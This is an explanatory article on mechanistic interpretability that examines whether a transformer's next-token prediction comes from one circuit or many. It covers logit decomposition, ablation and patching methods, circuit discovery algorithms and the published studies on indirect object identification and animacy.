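# How many circuits produce a transformer's next token

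## How a transformer's prediction is a sum, and what a circuit is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for continuing that text. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the token with the highest score is the model's prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of the network produce that prediction, and by what steps. They usually explain it in terms of circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, with the connections between them, that reproduces a specified behaviour under a specified test.

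Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, answers "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built a task from sentences like this and called it indirect object identification, because the right answer is the person who receives the drink. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. One set of parts may have produced "Mary", or the model may contain several sets that could each have produced it alone, or several mechanisms may each have raised the score a little. Researchers have defended each of these answers, mostly with evidence from small models that anyone can download, and they do not always count the same thing.

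### The prediction as a sum

At every token position, the model keeps a running vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. The model then updates this vector through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of parts. An attention head gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the vector at the current one. A feed-forward block transforms the vector at a single position and adds its result there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of the transformer on this running vector, called the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. The paper also shows why heads can be treated separately. In the usual description, the outputs of a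 layer's heads are stacked and multiplied by one shared matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum, with one vector from each head.

Any part that adds its own vector to the residual stream is a component. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one feed-forward block, which makes 156 components. Write $x_0$ for the starting vector at the last position and $c_i$ for the vector that component $i$ adds there. The final state of the stream is

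$$r = x_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{156}.$$

To score a token $t$, the model normalises $r$ and takes its dot product with a fixed vector $u_t$ that belongs to that token. The normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries of $r$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Everything except the division is linear or constant, so it folds into $u_t$ and a per-token constant $b_t$. The division is awkward because $\sigma$ depends on the whole of $r$. The convention, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe, is to treat $\sigma$ as a constant. With the value from the run under study,

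$$\text{logit}(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x_0\cdot u_t + \sum_i c_i\cdot u_t\Big) + b_t .$$

The term $c_i\cdot u_t/\sigma$ is the direct contribution of component $i$ to token $t$, and it can be negative. A component's contribution to "Mary" minus its contribution to "John" is its share of the margin, the gap between the two logits. This decomposition describes a single run exactly. It predicts the effect of removing a component less reliably, because the removal also changes $\sigma$. But $\sigma$ is the same for every token, so (ignoring the constants $b_t$) a change in it scales all margins by the same factor and doesn't change the order of the candidates.

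A toy case with four components and two candidate tokens shows how quickly it gets difficult to count circuits. Let $\sigma$ be 1, and let the starting vector and the constants contribute nothing. Heads A and B copy the name that occurs once, block F slightly favours "John", and head N works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two heads like N in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name.

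| Component | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Added to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Head B | 1.8 | 0.4 | +1.4 |
| Feed-forward block F | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Head N | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.3 | +2.2 |

A margin of 2.2 gives "Mary" a probability of 90%. Deleting A reduces the margin to 0.7, and deleting B reduces it to 0.8, so "Mary" still leads in both cases. If both are deleted, "John" leads by 0.7. With everything else set to zero, A alone gives "Mary" a lead of 1.5, and B alone gives 1.4. The table equally supports describing this as one circuit of two heads, two circuits of one head each, or a total to which four parts contribute.

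The sum can be split further. A feed-forward block's output is itself a sum over its neurons, each of which contributes a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's current activation. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. Ferrando and colleagues give the direct contributions of individual neurons and positions.

In real networks, unlike in the toy case, each $c_i$ depends on what earlier components added. A component can have a direct contribution near zero and still be indispensable, because a later component uses its output. In Wang and colleagues' account of the "Mary and John" task, the heads that detect the second "John" matter mainly because they affect where later heads attend. A component's direct contribution doesn't include its effects on later components.

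### The computation graph, and how to switch off part of it

Researchers draw the model as a graph whose edges show which components feed into which. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a component that computes $f(a+b)$ gets one edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$. Every component reads the sum of all earlier outputs from the residual stream, so it has an edge from every earlier component, however many layers lie between. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. That count gives each head three separate inputs, for its queries (what the current position looks for), its keys (what other positions offer for matching) and its values (what the head copies). With a single input per head, the same network has 11,611 edges. Neither graph is the only correct one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery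 for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists how finely to divide the model as a choice researchers make before the experiments begin.

A circuit is a subgraph of such a graph, and definitions differ mainly in what they require of it. Wang and colleagues define it as the subgraph "responsible for some behavior". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it in explicitly operational terms, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task, and notes that the circuit found depends on the graph, the selection method and the measure.

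All of these definitions require some way to switch off whatever lies outside the subgraph, and no neutral way exists. Switching off a component is called ablation, and it has three common forms. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some set of prompts, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt. The choice can determine whether a head seems necessary for a prediction. Zero ablation of head A leaves a margin of 0.7. If A's average output over other prompts adds 0.9 to "Mary" and 0.6 to "John", mean ablation leaves a margin of 1.0, so "Mary" is still predicted in both cases. But if A's output is resampled from the prompt in which Mary gives the drink and "John" is the right answer, A adds 0.5 to "Mary" and 2.0 to "John", the margin drops to −0.8, and the prediction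 flips.

Wang and colleagues argue against replacing a component's output with zero because later components may rely on its average output as a kind of constant. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice. They instead used the component's mean output over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the task's sentences would still carry the information that one name occurs twice. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, use a circle to illustrate a weakness of means. If a component's outputs lie around the rim, their average is the centre, which the component never produces. Resampling avoids this by using a value that the component did produce.

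Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) defend zeros instead in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. They point out that averages and resampled values still carry traces of the original input, so a circuit tested that way gets help from parts the test was supposed to remove. Both objections seem right, and the methods answer different questions. Resampling shows which parts carry the difference between two similar prompts. Zeroing shows whether a subgraph can do the task alone, but it runs the network in a state that never occurred in training.

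### Necessity, sufficiency and the other tests

The standard experiment, activation patching, takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt. In the corrupted run, it processes a variant without the relevant information. For the "Mary and John" sentence, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes the two original names about equally likely. The third run repeats one of the first two, but with a component's value replaced by its value from the other. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the model to answer correctly. Putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient, by measuring how far it restores the correct answer. Experimenters can also patch a single edge, so that only the component at its far end receives the altered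 value. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the effect by the margin, because components that raise both names equally cancel out, and because raw probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

A sufficient component is unnecessary exactly when other components can produce the same answer without it. In the toy case, A and B are each sufficient but neither is necessary, so an experimenter who zeroed one head at a time would find no head that the answer depended on.

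The main criterion for a whole circuit is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit matches the full model when everything outside it is ablated. Hanna and colleagues measure it as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. Wang and colleagues compare average margins, and their circuit of 26 attention heads keeps 87% of the full model's. Conmy and colleagues compare the full output distributions using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Yu and colleagues count how often the circuit gives the right answer. These measures can give very different results. Head A alone still predicts "Mary", so its accuracy is perfect, but it produces only 68% of the margin. A and B together produce a margin of 2.9, which is larger than the intact model's because the circuit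 leaves out the parts that lower it. If faithfulness means closeness to the full model, this excess is also an error, so Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their effect.

The score also depends on which edges researchers keep and which ablation they use. Some keep only the edges that a method has selected, while others keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in experiments on five models from Pythia, a family of small open models. As for the ablation, a circuit that still does the task when everything outside it is set to zero is a standalone circuit, which Chen and colleagues call a sheaf. Many published circuits are not standalone. When Yu and colleagues ran well-known ones in isolation, performance fell to near-random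 levels.

Faithfulness alone cannot reveal a second circuit. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, side by side and answers correctly if either one does. $C_1$ is perfectly faithful but accounts for only half of what the model does. They therefore also require completeness, which means that removing any subset $K$ of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two performing alike. $C_1$ fails because when $K$ is the whole of $C_1$, the circuit is empty but the model still works through $C_2$. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so in practice Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Yu and colleagues use a test that takes less computation, in which they remove the circuit and check that the remaining network fails. In the toy case, {A} is incomplete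 by either standard, because the rest of the network still puts "Mary" ahead by 0.7. {A, B} passes Yu and colleagues' test, because the rest of the network predicts "John".

The word "minimal" also has two meanings, which can give different counts. Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if every member matters once some other members have been removed. If A and B can each produce the answer alone, {A, B} is minimal in this sense, because the answer depends on A once B is removed and on B once A is removed. The count is then one circuit. In the plain sense, a sufficient set is minimal if removing any member loses the answer. {A} and {B} are each minimal in that sense, so the count is two.

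Researchers compare two circuits by their overlap, $|E_1\cap E_2|/|E_1\cup E_2|$, which is the number of edges (or components) they share divided by the number in at least one of them. It is also called intersection over union (IoU) or the Jaccard index. Two circuits of 100 edges with 20 in common have an overlap of 20/180, or 11%. Overlap measures shared structure and is a poor guide to function. Hanna and colleagues found methods whose circuits overlapped strongly with a reference circuit but still differed in faithfulness. Overlap also depends on whether circuits are made of components or neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in Google's Gemma-2 models. Component-level circuits selected by one attribution method had overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00, while overlap between neuron-level circuits averaged at most 0.12. The component-level circuits for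 Boolean logic and the "Mary and John" task were identical, even though the tasks are different.

### How researchers find circuits

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, backwards from the output. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The algorithm starts with the complete graph and visits the nodes from output to input. For each edge into a node, it replaces the edge's activation with the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much further this moves the output distribution from the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold, it permanently removes the edge. On a task with prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next number should exceed 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. The method scales poorly because it needs a separate pass through the model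 for each edge. It is also greedy. If two edges can substitute for each other, it is likely to remove the one it tests first and then have to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues report a case in which the order of testing changed the result.

Gradient attribution replaces these separate experiments with an estimate. Edge attribution patching (EAP), described by Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiplies the change in an edge's activation under corruption by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to that activation: $(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})\cdot\partial L/\partial e$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, and the $k$ highest-scoring edges form the circuit. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variance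 in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), though EAP still recovered published circuits better than ACDC on average. A gradient can also be near zero at the clean input even when fully replacing the activation would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) between the corrupted and the clean input. Their variant, EAP-IG, found circuits at least as faithful as EAP's. EAP also scores each edge without considering whether the others are present, so two parts that can substitute for each other can both look unimportant.

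Learned masks deal with all the edges together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) attaches to each edge a number between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted activations. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's while the share of removed edges rises towards a target. A cut-off then turns each number into keep or drop. On CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, this method found circuits of about 0.04% of the edges that matched the full model on Boolean expressions. DiscoGP, by Yu and colleagues, can mask individual weights as well as edges and replaces whatever it removes with zeros. Its objective also rewards a leftover network that performs at chance, to find circuits that are both standalone and complete.

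Each of these methods normally returns one subgraph per run. When a published diagram shows a single circuit, that is partly because of the method, and the diagram alone cannot rule out other circuits in the model.

### What "many circuits" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three situations. In one, the network contains alternative subgraphs, each of which would do the task with the rest of the network switched off. {A} and {B} are such alternatives in the toy case, and the prediction is overdetermined because they share no member. Chen and colleagues claim that the "Mary and John" task also has standalone circuits that each solve it and have almost no edges in common.

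A different idea is that several mechanisms run at once and their outputs add up. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model recalls a fact by adding contributions from multiple independent mechanisms. In this case, no single mechanism has to be enough on its own. Suppose A and B each added only 0.6 to the margin, while F and N still subtracted 0.7. "Mary" would win by 0.5 with both heads in place and lose by 0.1 if either head were removed. Yet A would still pass the test for a standalone circuit, because that test also turns off F and N. Whether one contribution to the sum counts as a circuit can therefore depend on whether the test leaves the opposing components on.

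Some components are backups, which contribute little to the answer in the intact model but take over after damage. Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the right name to the output only after experimenters knock out the heads that normally do so. This partial recovery is a form of self-repair, and it distorts removal tests. If head N contributed nothing whenever A was missing, deleting A would lower the margin by only 1.0, although A directly contributes 1.5. A backup is another route to "Mary" in a damaged network, but it may have contributed almost nothing to the intact network's prediction.

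Chen and colleagues distinguish backups from their own alternatives, which they regard as a feature of normal operation. The difference is real in principle but harder to establish by experiment, because a standalone test zeroes nearly the whole network, which does far more damage than removing a few heads. A subgraph that passes the test can do the task under those conditions, but its role in the undisturbed run needs separate evidence. A model may also use different mechanisms for different prompts within the same task, and a circuit averaged over all the prompts can blend them.

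Researchers with different views on how many circuits produce a token are often answering different questions from among these. One might find two disjoint subgraphs that are each enough to predict "Mary", while another adds up the direct contributions to "Mary" on a single prompt. Both can be right, even if one reports two circuits and the other a single sum, because the first result describes what the network could do with most of it switched off and the second describes what it did on that prompt.

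## The view that each behaviour has one circuit

Most published circuit diagrams rest on the view that a model has one mechanism for a given behaviour and uses it whenever a prompt calls for that behaviour. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) state this view in *Circuit Fingerprints*: "Circuits in transformers are not constructed dynamically for each input." On their account, training builds the circuit into the weights, so the components that find the indirect object work the same way in a prompt about Mary and John as in one about Alice and Bob. Researchers who take this approach argue that a single circuit can explain a behaviour in detail, and that removing it can leave no comparable circuit behind. They rarely claim to have proved that no second circuit exists.

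### The circuit for "Mary and John"

The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small in 2022. A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes.

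| Class | Heads | Role in the "Mary and John" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
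| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the previous-token heads first record at "went" that the token before it was "John". At the second "John", the induction heads use that record to find "went", while the duplicate-token heads find the first "John" directly. Both groups write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this signal from the second "John" and change the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name.

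Wang and colleagues established these links with path patching, which changes a head's output only for a chosen receiver. They took the head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names, held the other heads at their original values, and measured how far the margin fell. They also tested what the S-inhibition heads transmit, by replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The resulting margins fit a simple formula:

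$$\text{margin} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t .$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the heads carry the original position signal and −1 if they carry the reverse. The variable $t$ is 1 if they carry the repeated name itself, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The formula's average error was 7% of the original margin. The position of the repeated name mattered more than its identity. Reversing both signals turned a lead of 3.55 for the right name into a lead of 3.16 for the wrong one.

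The two negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction, which makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, so that its loss is lower when its prediction is wrong. They belong in the circuit if its purpose is to reproduce the model's behaviour, including this lower confidence, but not if its only purpose is to get the answer right.

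The circuit did well on Wang and colleagues' criteria of faithfulness and minimality, but badly on completeness. Its average margin was 3.10, against 3.56 for the full model, and every head in it accounted for at least 1% of the original margin in their minimality test. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and measured the gap between the two. The gap stayed small when they removed heads at random or a whole class at once. When they searched for the sets of heads that produced the largest gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so components outside the circuit mattered. They couldn't interpret these sets. All these experiments left the feed-forward blocks running.

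Faithfulness alone is a weak basis for choosing between circuits. A comparison circuit with only 13 heads, and no negative or backup name movers, had an average margin within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one failed even the easier completeness tests.

The explanation did correctly predict a behaviour of the intact model. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about the right person, "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John hands something over. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause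 the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates, but it does not show which heads detect them.

### What stricter tests found

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed three statistical tests for circuits. The first, equivalence, requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often. The second, independence, requires that after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score is statistically independent of the full model's. The third, minimality, compares the effect of removing each edge in the circuit with the effect of removing an edge from a random path added to it. An edge counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing one from the random path.

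They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from programs that researchers had compiled into transformer weights, so the correct circuits were known. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models: one for continuing repeated sequences (induction), one for predicting the next argument name in Python documentation (docstring), and the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small.

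| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Defenders can reply that the published circuits are approximate descriptions of real mechanisms. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect, but pruning would fix that failure to be minimal. The failure on independence is harder to dismiss, because it means that information related to the task remained outside the circuit. But it doesn't establish that there is a second circuit. With the circuit removed, a network that no longer solves the task could still do slightly better on the sentences that the full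 model finds easy, and that would be enough to fail the test.

A circuit can also match the model well on average and still give a different answer on some prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) lists the input pairs on which published circuits perform worst. In one docstring example, the full model predicts "node", the next argument in the function. When activations from the other prompt in the pair replace those outside the circuit, the circuit predicts "file", an argument from that other prompt. The parts outside the circuit therefore determined the answer. One of the worst greater-than cases is much milder, because the model and the circuit both rank "95" first.

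Fixing failures like the docstring one may require only a few more edges. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment by Nainani and colleagues in which the model reused the original circuit, with additional input edges, on variants of the IOI prompt. The paper warns against assuming either reuse or failure in a new setting. On this evidence, the 2022 circuit captures an important part of how GPT-2 small solves the task, but its exact boundary is unreliable.

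### Circuits that recur

Circuits similar to the IOI circuit turn up in another model and another task, which suggests that it isn't an accident of one model or one set of prompts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all the same classes of heads in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model from the same family. They then traced a second task, Colored Objects, in which the prompt describes several objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Here too the model detects a repeated word ("pencil") and uses it to choose which word to copy. The main difference is that the repetition steers the copying heads away from the wrong word in IOI and towards the right one in Colored Objects.

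Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for each task and found that 25 of the 32 heads were common to both, an overlap of 78%. Overlap between whole components is weak evidence by itself, since unrelated tasks in Gemma-2 models can have identical component-level circuits. Their repair experiment is stronger evidence. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the prompt but chose correctly only 49.6% of the time, because the S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal across all the colours. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in IOI, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads changed in the ways expected from the IOI circuit. The researchers could therefore use their understanding of one task to fix the other, which suggests that the shared heads do work as a unit.

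In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for recurring circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at up to 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint they used EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over several points, to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens at every scale, just before or as the models learned the IOI task. Later in training, individual heads sometimes lost their role and others took over, but the steps of the IOI algorithm stayed the same. Larger models generally had larger circuits, and circuit size could fluctuate considerably even while the algorithm stayed the same.

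Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm persisted across checkpoints while the heads that carried it out changed, which supports a weaker claim than "one behaviour, one subgraph". They also kept only one circuit per checkpoint and note that there is no definitive way to check that a circuit is complete. Their results don't show whether a checkpoint contained a second circuit that ran the same algorithm.

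The negative heads in GPT-2 small oppose the right answer, but similar heads in other models support it. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found one that attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers its logit. This head contributed more to the margin than any other. Tigges and colleagues found that comparable heads in Pythia also help, because they lower the logit of the repeated name.

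Different search methods can also lead to the same heads. Saurez and colleagues ran each candidate answer, such as "Paris" or "Rome", through a model by itself and took the difference between the final-layer vectors. They scored each component by how far its output moved along that direction when the prompt changed. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this method picked out the same critical heads in layers 9 to 11 as EAP-IG, without using gradients. The agreement makes it less likely that those heads are an artefact of one technique. But both methods select the components that respond most to a contrast between two prompts, so they could both miss the same alternative circuit if its components respond more weakly.

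### Deleting the circuit and searching again

A more direct way to look for a second circuit is to delete the first and repeat the search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (July 2026) with GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They studied how a model decides whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for an inanimate cause. They measured the average logit of roughly 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. They kept only the prompt pairs that the model handled correctly (45% to 50% of them) and used 500 of these to find a circuit with EAP-IG.

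The smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness used 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Repeating the search with different prompts gave nearly the same circuits, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced the full model's faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056. When Punzo and colleagues removed other sets of 20 high-ranked edges, faithfulness never fell below 0.58.

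They then deleted the whole selected circuit and ran the same search on what was left. The best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.0004 in GPT-2 small and even less in the other three models. When they deleted only the top 20 edges, the best new circuits had faithfulness between 0.016 and 0.056. The researchers conclude that the original circuit isn't an arbitrary choice among many equivalent ones. They add that a backup could still exist, spread over a much larger set of edges, or might appear only with a different objective or different data.

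Two features of the experiment make a rival circuit hard to detect. The experiment measured faithfulness by running the corrupted prompt and restoring clean values only along the candidate circuit's edges. Every other edge carried values from the prompt with the opposite answer, so a rival had to outweigh them. A standalone circuit, like those Chen and colleagues report, could fail under these conditions. The models also seem to have a bottleneck. The connection from the input to the first feed-forward block scored among the highest, although that block contributes little directly to the answer. Later components apparently depend on what it does with the verb. If two mechanisms both needed that early step, deleting it would disable both.

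The circuits were also too specific to their original task to be a general mechanism for animacy. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the prompts and the possible answers, the circuits' accuracy fell to between 5% and 52%, while the full models still scored 84% to 94%. When they kept the original pairs but asked for named people and things, a new search found circuits that had an overlap of only about 0.4 to 0.7 with the old ones. They describe their result as a robust circuit for this behaviour but not "*the* circuit for animacy".

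### Models trained to have small circuits

Another strategy is to train a model whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few channels (single entries) of the residual stream. An ordinary dense model has far more connections, and many may carry traces of the same information.

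Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while meeting an accuracy target, and they fixed every removed node at its average activation. Their nodes were individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to a residual channel, so their circuits were much finer-grained than Wang and colleagues'. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those that performed the tasks equally well in a dense model with the same ability to predict code. Each circuit could do its task with all other nodes removed, and removing only the circuit severely impaired the model.

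In one task, the model must close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first feed-forward block turns the opening mark into two signals. One shows that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. Readers can follow every step, which is not true of the IOI circuit.

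Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the intact model did fail this way. Dense models of similar ability failed too, so they may use a related method.

These are the clearest examples of compact circuits that are both necessary and sufficient, but that clarity comes partly from the training method. Keeping most weights at zero discourages a model from using more neurons than it needs for a concept, and a spare copy of a circuit would need extra neurons. Even so, the bracket circuit contained some apparently redundant nodes. The researchers removed these by hand and rescaled others to compensate, so the resulting diagram shows one pathway where the trained model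 had some duplication.

Ordinary models may also be organised differently. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones, could be explained one at a time. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, so they don't expect to build leading models this way. Their results show that a transformer can have small, well-isolated circuits, but give less reason to think that GPT-2 or Llama does.

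### Why one good circuit does not exclude another

A circuit that passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity can still contain two circuits, as the pair of heads A and B does in the toy case. Suppose that removing a circuit $C$ makes the model fail, and that adding components to a working set never stops it from working. Any other sufficient set must then share at least one member with $C$, because the model would still work after the removal if a sufficient set lay entirely outside $C$. This rules out a separate duplicate, but it allows several overlapping circuits or several circuits inside $C$. In GPT-2 small, the deleted animacy circuit contained 3,188 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, so it was easily large enough to contain smaller sufficient sets. A search restricted to the edges outside it could not have found them.

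The assumption that extra components do no harm also doesn't always hold, as the negative name movers show. A set of components outside $C$ might work alone but fail when these opposing components are switched on. Defenders of the one-circuit view can fairly reply that a subgraph which works only with the opposing components switched off doesn't explain what the intact model does. This reply is directly relevant to Chen and colleagues' standalone circuits for the "Mary and John" task.

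## The view that many different circuits do the same task

Chen and colleagues take their standalone circuits as evidence that a model has many ways of doing one task, and that a search returns whichever one it happens to reach. They call the opposite assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, which holds that each function of a language model depends on a single internal mechanism, or nearly so. They consider each circuit published by other researchers a real mechanism, but only "one valid realisation among many".

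### Counting every circuit in a toy network

Nobody can list all the circuits in GPT-2 small, because its 32,491 edges have about $10^{9780}$ subsets. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search completely. These were plain feed-forward networks, with no attention or residual stream. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every subgraph that linked the inputs to the output, without the rest of the network, and counted it as a perfect circuit if it made no errors. They found 85 perfect circuits in this network, which had only 18 connections.

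They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a piece of logic. An interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron, and sets a threshold on the neuron's activation that separates 0 from 1. Each gate, applied to the values in the previous layer, must give the value read from its neuron's activation. Often more than one threshold works. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and its activation is the number of them that are 1. The neuron is an OR gate with a threshold of 0.5 and an AND gate with a threshold of 1.5. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

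Starting from the algorithm also gave more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could stand for their intermediate steps, requiring that changing those neurons affect the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would affect the formula's result. They found 159 ways to place the two formulas in the network, and both formulas fitted perfectly.

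When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. These medians are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. The number of circuits was much lower than the number of interpretations.

Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues fixed the width at three and trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of interpretations fell significantly up to four gates and then showed no clear change. They had expected a fall because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Noise in the training inputs also reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, although each circuit then had more interpretations.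 Language models are far wider than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the toy results don't predict which effect is stronger in them.

A larger example used images of handwritten zeros and ones. Its network had 784 inputs and layers of 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. The researchers separated the part from the first three-neuron layer onwards and found 3,209 valid circuits in it. Any valid circuit in the earlier part could connect to any of these. The complete earlier part is itself a valid circuit, so the whole network must have at least 3,209. But circuits that all use the complete earlier part would share its 117,120 connections and differ only among the last 21, an overlap of more than 99.9%.

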